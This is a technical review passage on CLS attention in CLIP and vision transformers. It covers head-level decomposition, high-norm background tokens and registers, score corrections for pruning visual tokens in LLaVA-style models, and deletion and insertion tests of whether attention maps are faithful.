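Neither the usual CLS score nor rollout distinguishes between heads, although heads can have very different functions. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) examined the 64 heads in the last four layers of a Large CLIP model. For each head, it searched about 3,500 sentences for the ones that best described how the head's output varied from image to image. The best matches for one head were all about colours. Other heads matched sentences about counting, shapes or individual letters.

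They then tested these labels by changing the model. The Waterbirds dataset places water birds and land birds on both water and land backgrounds, and CLIP often classifies the bird by the background. Replacing the output of the location heads with its average raised accuracy on the hardest group of images from 47.7% to 72.9%. Doing the same to ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five tries.

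In an average over 16 heads, the head for letters counts for one sixteenth, even if the user is asking about a shop sign. *Patch Pruning Strategy Based on Robust Statistical Measures of Attention Weight Diversity* (2025) therefore scores each patch by how much its CLS attention varies between heads. In the earlier two-head example, this rule would keep the dog and the ball, while the mean kept the dog and the grass. However, looking at heads individually doesn't fully separate their functions. Gandelsman and colleagues found no clear role for some heads, and *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) points out that CLIP learns far more concepts than it has heads, so each head must encode several.

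The encoder computes the attention map from the image alone, so the map can't depend on the question, however the heads are combined. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows this in CLIP's image-text matching, where raw attention and rollout give one map per image, whatever the caption. The paper's method instead multiplies each patch's value vector by its attention score and by the gradient of the matching score, which measures how much each component of the CLS update affects the match. For one photograph of a person, the word "holding" highlights the hands and "standing" highlights the legs. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that in classifiers, too, rollout gives the same map whichever class scores highest.

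An attention weight is never negative, so it can't indicate that a patch lowers a caption's score. Suppose a patch adds (0.2, −0.1) to the image vector, and two captions correspond to the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The patch raises the first caption's score by 0.2 and lowers the second's by 0.1.

### An exact split of CLIP's output

CLIP's design allows a much more complete calculation. Its final image vector is a projection of the CLS token, and the CLS token is the sum of its starting vector and every update that the layers added. Each attention update is in turn a sum over heads and tokens. Gandelsman and colleagues used this to write the part of the output that comes from attention as a sum of separate terms, one for each token i (the patches and the CLS token itself), layer l and head h:

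c(i, l, h) = P × a(i, l, h) × W(l, h) × z(i, l)

Here a is the attention weight, z is the token's vector as it enters the layer, W combines the head's value and output matrices, and P is CLIP's final projection. Every term is a vector in CLIP's shared image and caption space, so its dot product with a caption's vector is how much one patch adds to that caption's score through one head. In the Large model, an image of 576 patches has about 221,000 of these patch terms. The usual CLS score reduces them to 576 numbers from a single layer.

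The sum is exact if the scale of the final normalization is held fixed, but it includes only direct effects. A patch in layer 5 may also change what layer 20 adds, and that effect is counted in layer 20's terms. By the late layers, each vector z already contains information from other positions, so the split assigns contributions to positions in those layers, not to the original pixels.

Gandelsman and colleagues tested which terms matter by replacing them with their averages over a large set of images. Replacing all the feed-forward terms this way reduced the Large model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset, from 75.3% to 74.1%. Replacing the attention terms of every layer except the last four also made little difference. The second-to-last layer, which LLaVA's pruning methods usually use, is among those four. The first and middle layers that HiRED and HiPrune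 use affect CLIP's output almost entirely through later layers, although their attention maps may still locate objects well.

The full contributions also matched objects better than the weights did. On 4,276 ImageNet images with annotated outlines, they classified 75.2% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 65.7% for raw attention and 60.6% for rollout. Some of that gain comes from using the object's name, which the other two methods can't do.

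*TraceCLIP* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used the same terms to test how much the attention weights add. The test averaged the patch vectors in each region of a photograph that showed a known object, then checked whether the result was closest to the right category name. In the Base-size CLIP model, the value vectors from the last layer picked the right name 8.4% of the time. The contributions, which are those vectors multiplied by the CLS attention in each head, picked it 43.1% of the time. For the Large model, the figures were 7.4% and 47.1%. This is strong evidence that CLS attention selects useful content, at least when each head's weights stay with that head's values. The usual pruning score averages the weights across heads, so it loses that pairing.

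Zhao and colleagues found a smaller benefit from attention weights. When they gave every patch the same weight and kept only the value vectors and gradients, their maps became slightly less accurate but still did better than the rival methods. The gradient had probably already picked out the relevant parts of the value vectors, so the weights added less.

Other researchers have mostly used the split to find parts of CLIP that cause particular behaviour. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) applies it to all 384 heads of a Large model, and *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses it to find where a concept appears in an image.

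LLaVA's language model never receives the CLS token, so even this split doesn't measure how much each patch matters to LLaVA's answer. A patch could contribute almost nothing to CLIP's match between image and caption and still contain the detail needed to answer the user's question.

### Ranking patches well enough

Pruning patches doesn't require knowing each patch's exact contribution. A top-k rule only has to rank the useful patches above the cutoff, and the order of patches above or below it doesn't matter. If the rule keeps 128 of 576 patches, the best patch is kept whether it ranks 1st or 100th.

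There is good evidence that attention weights contain enough information for this kind of ranking. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) studied how to tell which earlier parts of a text influenced a language model's answer. Deleting parts one at a time and seeing what changes is reliable but takes a lot of compute. Averaging the attention weights over heads is faster but unreliable. They instead used a set of deletion experiments to learn how much each head should count, and the resulting score performed as well as methods that need many deletions for every new text. They also used the score to remove less important passages from the text supplied with a question, which improved the answers.

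This supports attention as a proxy that takes little compute, but it also suggests that the plain average discards much of the signal. Saving compute doesn't fully justify the plain average. Weighting by the length of the value vectors, as ATS does, adds very little work because the encoder already computes those vectors. Learned head weights require some deletion experiments in advance, but then add almost no compute per image. A score that depends on the question takes more compute, because another model has to process the question before pruning.

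Systematic errors are harder to make up for than random errors of the same size. If value lengths vary at random, the mistakes fall on different patches in different images, and neighbouring patches can often make up for the loss. But if a group of background patches gets large weights in nearly every image, those patches take up part of the budget every time.

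## Background patches that draw CLS attention

In CLIP and many other vision transformers, a few patch tokens on plain background receive far more CLS attention than the rest in nearly every image. These tokens are why CLS attention often highlights empty sky or a blank wall. Researchers described them in 2023, and have since traced them to a small set of neurons and learned to move them to any position in the image. This work has led to several ways of correcting the importance score, though researchers disagree about whether the tokens are worth keeping.

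### High-norm tokens and registers

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that DINOv2's features worked well for tasks such as estimating depth but poorly with LOST, a method that finds objects from a network's features and had worked well with the original DINO. DINOv2's attention maps had isolated bright spots on the background, as did those of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and of a classifier trained on labelled images. The original DINO's maps did not have these spots, so the clean outlines that made CLS attention popular came from an unusual model.

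The bright spots fell on tokens with very long vectors, called high-norm tokens. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. These high-norm tokens emerged around layer 15 of 40, only after the first third of training, and only in models of size Large or bigger.

Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours at the network's input to find out what these tokens contained. High-norm tokens came from patches that closely resembled their neighbours, as patches in a uniform background do. The researchers then trained linear models to extract information from individual tokens.

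| What the linear model predicts | From an ordinary token | From a high-norm token | From the CLS token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token's position in the grid | 41.7% correct | 22.8% correct | – |
| The patch's pixels (error, lower is better) | 18.4 | 25.2 | – |
| The image's ImageNet category | 65.8% correct | 69.0% correct | 86.0% correct |
| The type of aircraft in the image | 17.1% correct | 79.1% correct | 87.3% correct |

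A high-norm token holds less information about its own patch and more about the whole image than an ordinary token does. Darcet and colleagues proposed that large networks learn to recognize patches whose content is also available in neighboring patches, discard that content, and reuse the tokens to store and process information about the whole image.

To fix this, they gave the network spare tokens for this purpose, called registers. Like the CLS token, registers are learned vectors added to the input sequence, but they are discarded at the end. When the researchers trained new models with four registers each, the patch tokens had no high-norm outliers. DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3% to 84.8%, and LOST's score with DINOv2 on one set of photographs rose from 35.3 to 55.4. With OpenCLIP, however, the LOST score fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1. Registers also require training the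 encoder from scratch, so they can't fix the frozen CLIP encoder inside an existing LLaVA.

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the tests on more models and confirmed most of the findings for plain vision transformers. In OpenCLIP's Base model, a linear classifier got 69.5% on ImageNet from one high-norm token and 59.2% from one ordinary token. That model had at least as many high-norm tokens as OpenCLIP's much larger Huge model, so model size alone doesn't produce them. They also found that in the Large DINOv2, a patch could dominate the attention map even though its vector had an unremarkable norm, so a filter based on norm would miss it.

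The pattern changed in hierarchical transformers, which reduce the number of tokens as they go deeper. In PVT, for example, high-norm tokens were less useful than ordinary ones for classifying the image (63.5% accuracy against 69.3%), but a linear model could predict their exact position every time. CLIP's encoder is a plain vision transformer, so the original account should apply to it, but it may not hold for pruning methods that use other types of encoder.

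### Moving the outliers

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found the part of the network that creates the outliers. In OpenCLIP's Base model, the length of the longest patch vector jumped after the feed-forward network of layer 6, and very large CLS attention weights appeared immediately afterwards. A feed-forward network computes thousands of intermediate values, called neurons, for each token. Across 1,000 images, fewer than ten of these neurons had consistently large values at the outlier positions.

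The researchers then edited these "register neurons" as the network ran. For each one, they copied its highest value in the image to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The chosen patch became the outlier, and the CLS token's attention moved to it. They could also arrange the outliers in the shape of a heart. Editing random neurons had little effect. A patch can therefore get one of the highest CLS scores in the image without any change to the picture.

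A second experiment tested what happens to the content of a patch that becomes an outlier. CLIP often misclassifies an object if someone has written the name of a different object on it. When Jiang and colleagues moved the outliers onto the written word, the share of images misclassified this way fell from 50.5% to 7.5%. Covering the word's pixels with a plain colour gave almost the same result, 7.6%, so the outliers had erased the word. Losing the content of a patch of sky is harmless because the neighbouring patches show the same sky.

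The same edit can give a model registers without retraining. Jiang and colleagues added an extra token, initially all zeros, and moved the register neurons' values there instead of to any patch. The patch outliers disappeared, and OpenCLIP's accuracy at matching ImageNet images to category names stayed the same. Its CLS attention maps also matched object outlines better, with Jaccard similarity rising from 34.7 to 40.0, although the share of correctly labelled pixels fell from 76.0% to 74.2%. The similarity hardly changed for DINOv2 (38.3 to 38.9). Even without outliers, CLS attention is only a moderately good guide to where the object is.

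### How length affects attention despite LayerNorm

Before each attention step, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the components of each token's vector and rescales the result, so that every token's vector has the same length. The appendix of *Bifocal* explains how the vector's original length still affects attention.

The extra length comes from a few very large components, and LayerNorm's rescaling keeps the proportions between components. For example, ignoring the subtraction of the mean, rescaling an ordinary vector (1, 2, 2) and a high-norm vector (30, 2, 2) to length 1 gives about (0.33, 0.67, 0.67) and (1.00, 0.07, 0.07). The second vector points almost entirely along the first component, and its other two components, which equaled the ordinary vector's before rescaling, are now about a tenth as large.

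Let v be the direction, of length 1, in which high-norm tokens point. The rescaled vector of patch j is then

zⱼ = ‖z‖ × (ρⱼv + √(1 − ρⱼ²) uⱼ)

where ‖z‖ is the length that all tokens now share, ρⱼ is the patch's alignment (the cosine similarity between zⱼ and v), and uⱼ is a unit vector at right angles to v that holds everything else about the patch. In a head with key matrix W_K and CLS query q, the raw attention score is q · W_K zⱼ / √d. It is linear in zⱼ, so it splits into two terms:

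score of patch j = Gρⱼ + gⱼ

G = ‖z‖ × (q · W_K v) / √d

gⱼ = √(1 − ρⱼ²) × ‖z‖ × (q · W_K uⱼ) / √d

G contains nothing specific to patch j. The first term is therefore a bonus that depends only on the patch's alignment, and the second is its content score. Softmax exponentiates the sum, which turns it into a product, with Z for the total over all tokens:

aⱼ = exp(Gρⱼ) × exp(gⱼ) / Z

Suppose, for illustration, that G is 4, a patch of sky has an alignment of 0.9, and a patch on a dog has an alignment of 0.2. If their content scores are equal, the sky patch gets exp(4 × 0.7), or about 16 times, as much attention as the dog patch. The dog patch would need a content score 2.8 higher than the sky patch's to get equal attention. G differs between heads, and a head with negative G gives high-norm tokens less attention.

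The content score is also partly subject to this effect because it includes the factor √(1 − ρⱼ²). That factor is 0.44 for the sky patch and 0.98 for the dog patch, so the sky patch's own content counts less than half as much as the dog patch's. A high-norm token can therefore get a large score even though its content contributes little to it.

The algebra matters only if high-norm tokens point in similar directions across images and G is not close to zero. *Bifocal* checks this on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The mean cosine similarity between the high-norm directions of different images was 0.96, so the direction depends more on the encoder than on the image. A linear fit on alignment explained 59% to 67% of the variation in the raw scores, compared with 14% to 18% for a fit on length. The derivation predicts this difference because the attention step never receives the original length.

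The register neurons would explain why the direction is so stable. Each neuron in a feed-forward network adds the same learned vector to a token, scaled by the neuron's activation. If the same few neurons create the outliers in every image, they will push all the outliers in the same direction.

### How much of the score goes to the background

In the same tests, *Bifocal* reports that the eight longest of the 576 patch tokens in each image (1.4%) got 17% of the CLS attention in the median image on TextVQA, and 21% to 22% on GQA and two sets of photographs with annotated objects. Each got 14 to 19 times as much as an ordinary patch.

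The effect extends beyond these extreme cases. On GQA, the correlation between attention and length was 0.53 across all patches and 0.49 without the top eight. Filtering out a handful of outliers therefore leaves a weaker version of the same bias among the other patches. Some of the remaining correlation could be legitimate if slightly longer tokens tend to have more useful content.

*Bifocal* also tests where the top-ranked patches lie, using 600 images from each of five benchmarks for grounding, the task of locating the object that a phrase describes, usually by drawing a box around it. About 60% of the eight patches with the highest CLS attention were also among the eight with the longest vectors. Only about 10% of the eight top-ranked patches fell inside the correct box, which is lower than random choice would give, and the ranking didn't beat chance until about rank 20.

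This is strong evidence against reading the brightest spots of a CLS map as the object of interest. It is weaker evidence against pruning by the same score, because most budgets extend well past the top 20 tokens. The eight longest tokens, if all kept, would fill an eighth of a 64-token budget but only 4% of a 192-token budget. The box test also measures only a token's location. A phrase like "the man on the left" has one target, but other questions may depend on the rest of the scene.

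In *SinkPruner*, Li and colleagues found much the same tokens by looking at the distribution of token norms. Most patch tokens had a norm below 60, but about 1% formed a separate group with norms between roughly 60 and 250. These tokens consistently got the highest CLS attention. Among the tokens that a top-k rule keeps, the high-norm ones were almost identical to one another, while the others were much more varied. A pruning method that keeps six high-norm tokens therefore gets little more information than it would from one.

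### Which layer the score comes from

The outliers form partway through the encoder, so a score from an earlier layer should be less affected. *CAR* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured this at each encoder layer of InternVL3.5-8B, a vision-language model that cuts large images into tiles, using received attention rather than CLS attention. The table gives the share of the attention on patches that went to the top 1% of patches, and the share of all attention that went to the class token.

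| Encoder layers | Share of patch attention going to the top 1% of patches | Share of all attention going to the class token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | 2.4% to 6.3% | 3.3% to 7.1% |
| 12 | 6.7% | 13.8% |
| 13 to 15 | 12.2% to 13.5% | 17.4% to 22.8% |
| 16 to 23 | 17.9% to 26.8% | 31.2% to 38.8% |

In the last eight layers, the top 1% of patches got up to a quarter of the CLS attention. When the researchers pruned patches using scores from each layer in turn, accuracy on TextVQA and ChartQA (questions about charts) started to fall at about the depth where this concentration began to grow.

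For each candidate layer, they then pruned the patches, ran the model on a few hundred examples and counted how often its answers matched those of the unpruned model. They chose the layer with the most matches and repeated the procedure for its individual heads. The procedure doesn't need labelled answers. For InternVL, it selected layer 10 for question answering and layer 12 for grounding. For LLaVA-1.5, it selected layer 9 for grounding, far from the second-to-last layer that most methods for this model use.

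This agrees with *HiPrune*, which found that CLIP's attention overlaps most with objects in the middle layers, though *CAR* goes further by comparing answers instead of outlines. The result depends partly on how the method selects patches. It chooses a set that covers the image, giving more weight to high-scoring patches, and a plain top-k rule might do best with a different layer. The best choice also depends on the encoder. For Qwen2.5-VL, the search covered only the heads of the last layer, and single heads there worked better than the average of all 16.

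### What the repairs gain

Li and colleagues' *SinkPruner* removes the outliers directly. It replaces the 1% of patch tokens with the largest norms, which is six of LLaVA-1.5's 576, with their average. It then picks patches by CLS attention from the remaining tokens, adds others that differ from those already chosen, and prunes again inside the language model using text-to-image attention. Li and colleagues compared three versions of the method on MME and MMBench, two broad tests of image understanding, to measure what removing the outliers contributes.

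| Treatment of the high-norm tokens | MME | MMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them among the candidates | 1,705.6 | 59.9 |
| Delete them | 1,737.0 | 60.2 |
| Merge them into one token | 1,754.1 | 61.6 |

The unpruned model scores 1,862 on MME, so merging recovers about 2.6% of that score and deletion about 1.7%. The differences on MMBench are small. The complete method scores 61.6 in this comparison and 62.8 in the paper's main results for 64 tokens. This gap is almost as large as the gain from merging, although the settings may differ.

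The better evidence comes from adding the filter to VisionZip, a method that Li and colleagues didn't design. Removing the high-norm tokens before VisionZip's selection step raised its retention on MMBench from 92.9% to 94.9% with 64 tokens and from 89.2% to 91.8% with 32. Across MMBench and POPE, the gains ranged from 0.9 to 2.6 points. The gain on MMBench was larger with 32 tokens, as one would expect if the outliers took up a fixed number of the selected places.

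*Bifocal* corrects every patch's score instead of removing a few patches. For each image, it smooths the maps of attention and vector length, then fits a straight line that predicts attention from length across all 576 patches. A patch's new score is its height above or below that line. A background patch whose attention is no higher than its length predicts gets a score near zero, while a patch with a short vector and a lot of attention gets a high score.

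The correction moved the median high-norm token from rank 5–6 to rank 13–15, and more of the eight top-ranked patches fell inside the target box. Among the 5% of patches with the longest vectors, the share that ranked in the top tenth fell from 64–75% to 46–50%. By chance the share would be 10%, so much of the bias remained. A straight line can't fully correct an exponential effect, and the most extreme outliers stay well above it. The fit also removes any useful content that rises with vector length.

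It isn't clear how much accuracy this correction adds, because *Bifocal*'s strong results, especially on grounding, reflect several parts of the method together. *Bifocal* uses the corrected map to decide which words of the question should count most, and as one of three factors in a question-dependent score. It also combines the chosen patches with pooled tokens that cover the rest of the image.

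Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OccamToken*, use the test-time register from the neuron-editing work. They first measured how evenly the CLS token spreads its attention, using the effective number of attended tokens:

n_eff = exp(−Σ aᵢ log aᵢ)

The effective number of patches that receive CLS attention is 576 if all 576 patches get the same weight, and 1 if a single patch gets all of it. Moving the outliers' activations into a register raised this number from 42 to 281. The remaining patches then receive more of the attention, so the absolute differences between their weights are larger.

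The register also sets the cutoff. A patch survives if its CLS attention is at least a fixed multiple of the register's, so the number of patches kept varies from image to image. A second stage inside the language model applies a similar rule to text-to-image attention. With an average of 64 tokens, LLaVA-1.5-7B retained 98.1% of its full score, compared with 93.0% for VisionZip. Leaving out the first stage lowered accuracy at the same token budgets, but this doesn't isolate the value of absorbing the outliers, because the first stage also prunes patches and the second stage also takes the question into account.

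Only the *SinkPruner* experiments measure the repair on its own, and they suggest a gain of about one to three points at small budgets. This gain is useful in practice, but it is much smaller than one might expect, given that the patches the score ranks highest are mainly empty background.

### The case for keeping the outliers

Several researchers argue that these tokens are worth keeping because they contain information about the whole image. Arif and colleagues chose HiRED's final-layer score for this reason, and *Bifocal* weakens the high-norm tokens without excluding them. The linear tests above support the argument, since a classifier given one high-norm token identified the type of aircraft more than four times as often as one given an ordinary token. LLaVA's language model doesn't receive the CLS token, so the high-norm tokens may be the closest thing it gets to a summary of the image.

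The encoder depends on the outliers in some way, since OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy fell by about 20% when Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons to zero instead of moving their values to an extra token. But they found that a bias added to the attention computation could fill the outliers' role. So the encoder may need the outliers partly to absorb surplus attention, even if they also hold information about the image.

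In *OccamToken*, Li, Chen and colleagues masked either the half of the patches with the highest CLS attention or the half with the lowest. The cosine similarity between the register's vector before and after masking was 0.981 in one case and 0.967 in the other. They concluded that the register holds a global summary that doesn't depend on local details. The shared direction could be a simpler explanation. If a few enormous components dominate the vector in every image, the cosine similarity will be close to 1 almost regardless of the smaller components.

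Even if the encoder needs the outliers, the language model seems to perform as well without them when it has all the other patches. Jiang and colleagues added a test-time register to the CLIP encoder of a LLaVA model built on Llama 3, then discarded the register before the tokens reached the language model. The model's average score over eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2, and its score on each changed by less than one point. The language model's attention to the image also became easier to interpret, because the outliers had been drawing attention there too.

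A model that receives only 64 patches might have more use for a summary. In the *SinkPruner* comparison, which is the most relevant evidence here, merging the outliers did slightly better than deleting them, and both did better than leaving them in. Keeping one summary token therefore seems useful, but keeping several near-copies doesn't. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that adding registers to a classifier that already had the CLS token and the average patch token didn't help consistently, which suggests that much of the global information is available outside the registers. However, their classifier had a CLS token, and LLaVA's language model doesn't.

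The effect of pruning outliers also depends on when it happens. A method that prunes at the encoder's output drops them after the encoder has finished using them. Methods like EViT prune between layers, so dropping an outlier could disrupt the layers that follow. In these methods, a high CLS score may preserve a token that the encoder still needs, even though its patch shows only sky.

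## Deletion tests of attention maps

If a map of CLS attention shows what a model relies on, disturbing the places it highlights should change the model's output. Researchers have tested this either by changing the attention weights and keeping the input fixed, or by removing parts of the input. The first approach started a dispute about text models in 2019, a year before Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the vision transformer.

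### The debate over text models

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and pass information from each word's vector to its neighbours. One attention step then takes a weighted average of the vectors, from which a final layer makes a prediction. The weights play much the same role as the CLS row of the attention matrix in a vision transformer's last layer.

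They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word, and the change in the prediction when they left the word out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention scored 0.37 against the gradient and about 0.30 against leaving words out. On posts about hockey or baseball, every score was below 0.15. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, agreement with the gradient rose to about 0.65 on both tasks. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the encoder mixing information between words, and the late patch tokens of a vision transformer are mixed too.

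In a second experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network but replaced its attention weights. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", but another set that highlighted "was" gave the same prediction. Randomly shuffling that review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They concluded that a highlighted word can't be presented as the reason for a prediction if very different highlights would produce the same prediction. They limited this claim to recurrent networks.

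Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first experiment and rejected the second. They argued that a network learns its attention weights together with all its other parts, so weights picked by hand for one review don't belong to any model that training could produce. They also argued that attention could be one valid explanation without being the only one. The network reduces a film review, which averages 179 words, to a single number, so it's unsurprising that many weightings give the same result.

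They proposed four tests of their own:

- **Equal weights.** They trained networks whose attention was fixed to be uniform. On two sets of news articles these did almost as well as normal networks, so attention wasn't needed there and the tasks couldn't settle the question. On predicting diabetes from hospital notes, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- **Different random seeds.** They retrained the same network eight times to see how much its attention varies anyway. It varied little on short film reviews but a lot on some of the diabetes cases, where a different set of weights is therefore weak evidence of anything.
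- **An adversary trained as a whole model.** They trained a new network to match the old one's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, but the new weights differed less from the originals than the ones Jain and Wallace had picked review by review.
- **Transfer to another network.** They gave the weights to a simple network that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversary's weights.

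The swapping experiment shows that other attention weights can give the same prediction, but it doesn't show which words the network depends on. The transfer test shows that attention contains information about word importance that a different network can use. This is similar to using CLIP's attention to choose patches for LLaVA's language model, but it is a different question from whether attention explains the first network's decision.

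Whether attention explains a model's output remains an open theoretical question. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both sides of the debate rely mainly on experiments. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argue that the formal case against attention is wrong, but they defend "efficient attention", the part of the attention matrix that affects the output. On their account, a raw weight can still be misleading.

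### Deleting and inserting patches

Vision researchers mostly test attention maps by changing the image. In a deletion test, they rank the pixels or patches by the map, blank them out starting with the highest-ranked, and record the model's confidence in its answer after each step. If the map is right, confidence falls quickly and the area under the confidence curve (AUC) is small. An insertion test starts with a blank image and restores the highest-ranked patches first, so a good map gives a large AUC.

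Suppose an image of a dog has four patches, and a map ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4. The numbers below are the model's confidence that the image shows a dog, and the area is the mean of the five values.

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Insertion | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

The insertion row, read from right to left, also shows the result of deleting the *least* important patch first. Some papers report this deletion test instead, and the two tests are the same if they use the same colour for blank patches.

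Insertion is closer to pruning than deletion is, because it tests whether the kept patches are sufficient, while deletion tests how much the model relies on the removed ones. Keeping 64 of 576 patches corresponds to one point on an insertion curve, although in LLaVA the encoder processes the whole image before any token is dropped.

A map can do well on insertion and badly on deletion. *FovEx* (Panda, Vilas and colleagues, 2024) makes maps by searching for regions that let a classifier keep its answer when the rest of the image is blurred. On 5,000 ImageNet images, these maps had the best insertion score of any method compared (0.840), but their deletion score was 0.240, against 0.155 for the best other method (lower is better). The search looks for regions that are sufficient for the answer, and the classifier can often use other evidence when those regions are removed.

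### Results on CLIP

Zhao and colleagues ran both tests on the Base-size CLIP encoder with all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They changed 0.5% of the pixels at each of 100 steps and measured how often CLIP still matched the image to the right category name.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer CLS attention | 0.383 | 0.249 | −0.134 |
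| Attention rollout | 0.408 | 0.280 | −0.128 |
| Grad-ECLIP, all patches weighted equally | 0.254 | 0.372 | 0.118 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.137 |

Rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of all layers together, did no better than raw attention on deletion but slightly better on insertion. Both did much worse than Grad-ECLIP, which combines value vectors with the gradient of the matching score.

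Even a random ranking would get a negative difference in this test, because its 100 steps of 0.5% cover only half of the pixels. The deletion curve therefore includes only images that are at least half intact, and the insertion curve only images that are at least half blank. Over the full range, a random ranking's two areas would be equal on average. The study has no random ranking for comparison, so it shows that attention is a much poorer guide than Grad-ECLIP but not whether it is better or worse than chance.

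High-norm background tokens are a likely cause of the poor result. On 12,419 ImageNet images with outlined objects, the highest point of the raw attention map fell on the object in 12% of images, compared with 14% for rollout and 89% for Grad-ECLIP. Deleting background such as sky first will barely change CLIP's accuracy, so a map whose peak usually misses the object is at a disadvantage in the deletion test. Zhao and colleagues warn, however, that a map that finds the object isn't necessarily faithful.

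Their results also contain evidence in favour of attention. Grad-ECLIP rescales the CLS token's pre-softmax scores to run from 0 to 1 instead of applying softmax, because softmax concentrated nearly all the weight on a few patches and made the map look like raw attention. The rescaled weights added little on ImageNet, but when CLIP had to find the right image for a full caption, they raised the difference between insertion and deletion from 0.001 to 0.033. The CLS scores therefore contain useful information about location, but softmax exaggerates the highest of them.

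### Two objects in one image

The CLS row and rollout do not depend on which class someone asks about. In *What Helps—and What Hurts*, Su and Luo (2026) measured how much this limitation matters on a vision transformer trained as a classifier by comparing rollout with their own method, BiCAM. BiCAM multiplies attention weights, value vectors and the gradient of one chosen class, then sums the results over the last two thirds of the layers. It also keeps negative values, which mark patches that count against the class.

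This deletion test zeroes the 196 patches of each image one at a time, once from least to most important and once from most to least important. The faithfulness score is the area under the first deletion curve minus the area under the second.

| Images | Map | Least important first (higher is better) | Most important first (lower is better) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Rollout | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
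| ImageNet | BiCAM | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Two-class VOC | Rollout | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| Two-class VOC | BiCAM | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Two-class COCO | Rollout | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Two-class COCO | BiCAM | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The two methods differ by 0.11 on ImageNet, where most photographs have one main subject, and by 0.26 to 0.31 on images with two classes. The gap has little to do with BiCAM's design, because two older class-specific methods scored between 0.40 and 0.43 on the two-class images.

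A class-blind map fails here because it gives every class the same ranking of patches. Suppose a photograph shows an elephant and a zebra, with three patches on each. Deleting patches in the order given by a class-specific map for "elephant" removes the elephant in three deletions. If a class-blind map alternates between the animals, this takes five deletions, two of which remove zebra patches. Ranking all the elephant patches first would fix the curve for "elephant" but make the one for "zebra" worse, since the zebra would only start to disappear at the fourth deletion, so no single ranking is best for both. If the classifier's class probabilities add up to 1, removing the zebra can also raise the probability of "elephant".

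On the two-class images, rollout falls behind mostly when the test deletes the most important patches first. On VOC, it trails BiCAM by 0.24 in that test, but by only 0.07 when the least important patches are deleted first, which is the order a pruning method uses. In an image with two animals, a class-blind map is a poor explanation of why the model answered "elephant", but it may still be a reasonable way to choose background patches to discard, because it keeps both animals for later questions. With a very small token budget, patches from the two animals would start to compete for places.

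### Rollout on wafer maps

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* reports a much better result for attention. The task is to identify the pattern of faults in 64×64-pixel maps of silicon wafers that mark which chips are faulty. A very small vision transformer explained by rollout had the steepest deletion curve, with an area under the curve of 0.211. Three other networks explained by Grad-CAM, a method that weights a network's internal feature maps by the gradient of the class score, had areas from 0.432 to 0.525.

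That comparison changes the network and the explanation method at the same time. The study's controls on the small transformer alone are more informative.

| Ranking of pixels | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| RISE | 0.093 |
| Attention rollout | 0.211 |
| Last-layer CLS attention | 0.367 |
| Random order | 0.480 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 |

The rollout and CLS figures are averages over three trained copies of the model. The other figures come from one copy, on which rollout scored 0.221. RISE blanks out random parts of the image 4,000 times and scores each pixel by the model's confidence when that pixel was visible.

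The last-layer CLS attention beat a random order here, and rollout beat it by a wide margin. Grad-CAM was no better than random on this transformer and about the same as random on two of the other networks, so part of rollout's lead came from comparison with a weak method. RISE, which probes the model directly, did far better than either attention map.

The wafer task is also well suited to attention maps. Each image has one kind of fault pattern, so it matters little that the map doesn't distinguish between classes, and the model is much smaller than those in which Darcet and colleagues found high-norm tokens.

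The result also depended on the deletion method. When the researchers blurred the selected pixels instead of setting them to zero, rollout's area rose to 0.693 and one of the Grad-CAM networks had the best score, 0.559. Zero is the value of the empty background in a wafer map, so zeroing a faulty chip erases it cleanly, whereas blurring can leave traces of a compact cluster of faults. On MVTec, a set of product photographs with and without defects, rollout on a pretrained small transformer got 0.770 and last-layer CLS attention got 0.857, both worse than RISE at 0.656. Rollout did poorly at ranking the pixels that the model used, yet its map overlapped the true defects more than any of the Grad-CAM maps did.

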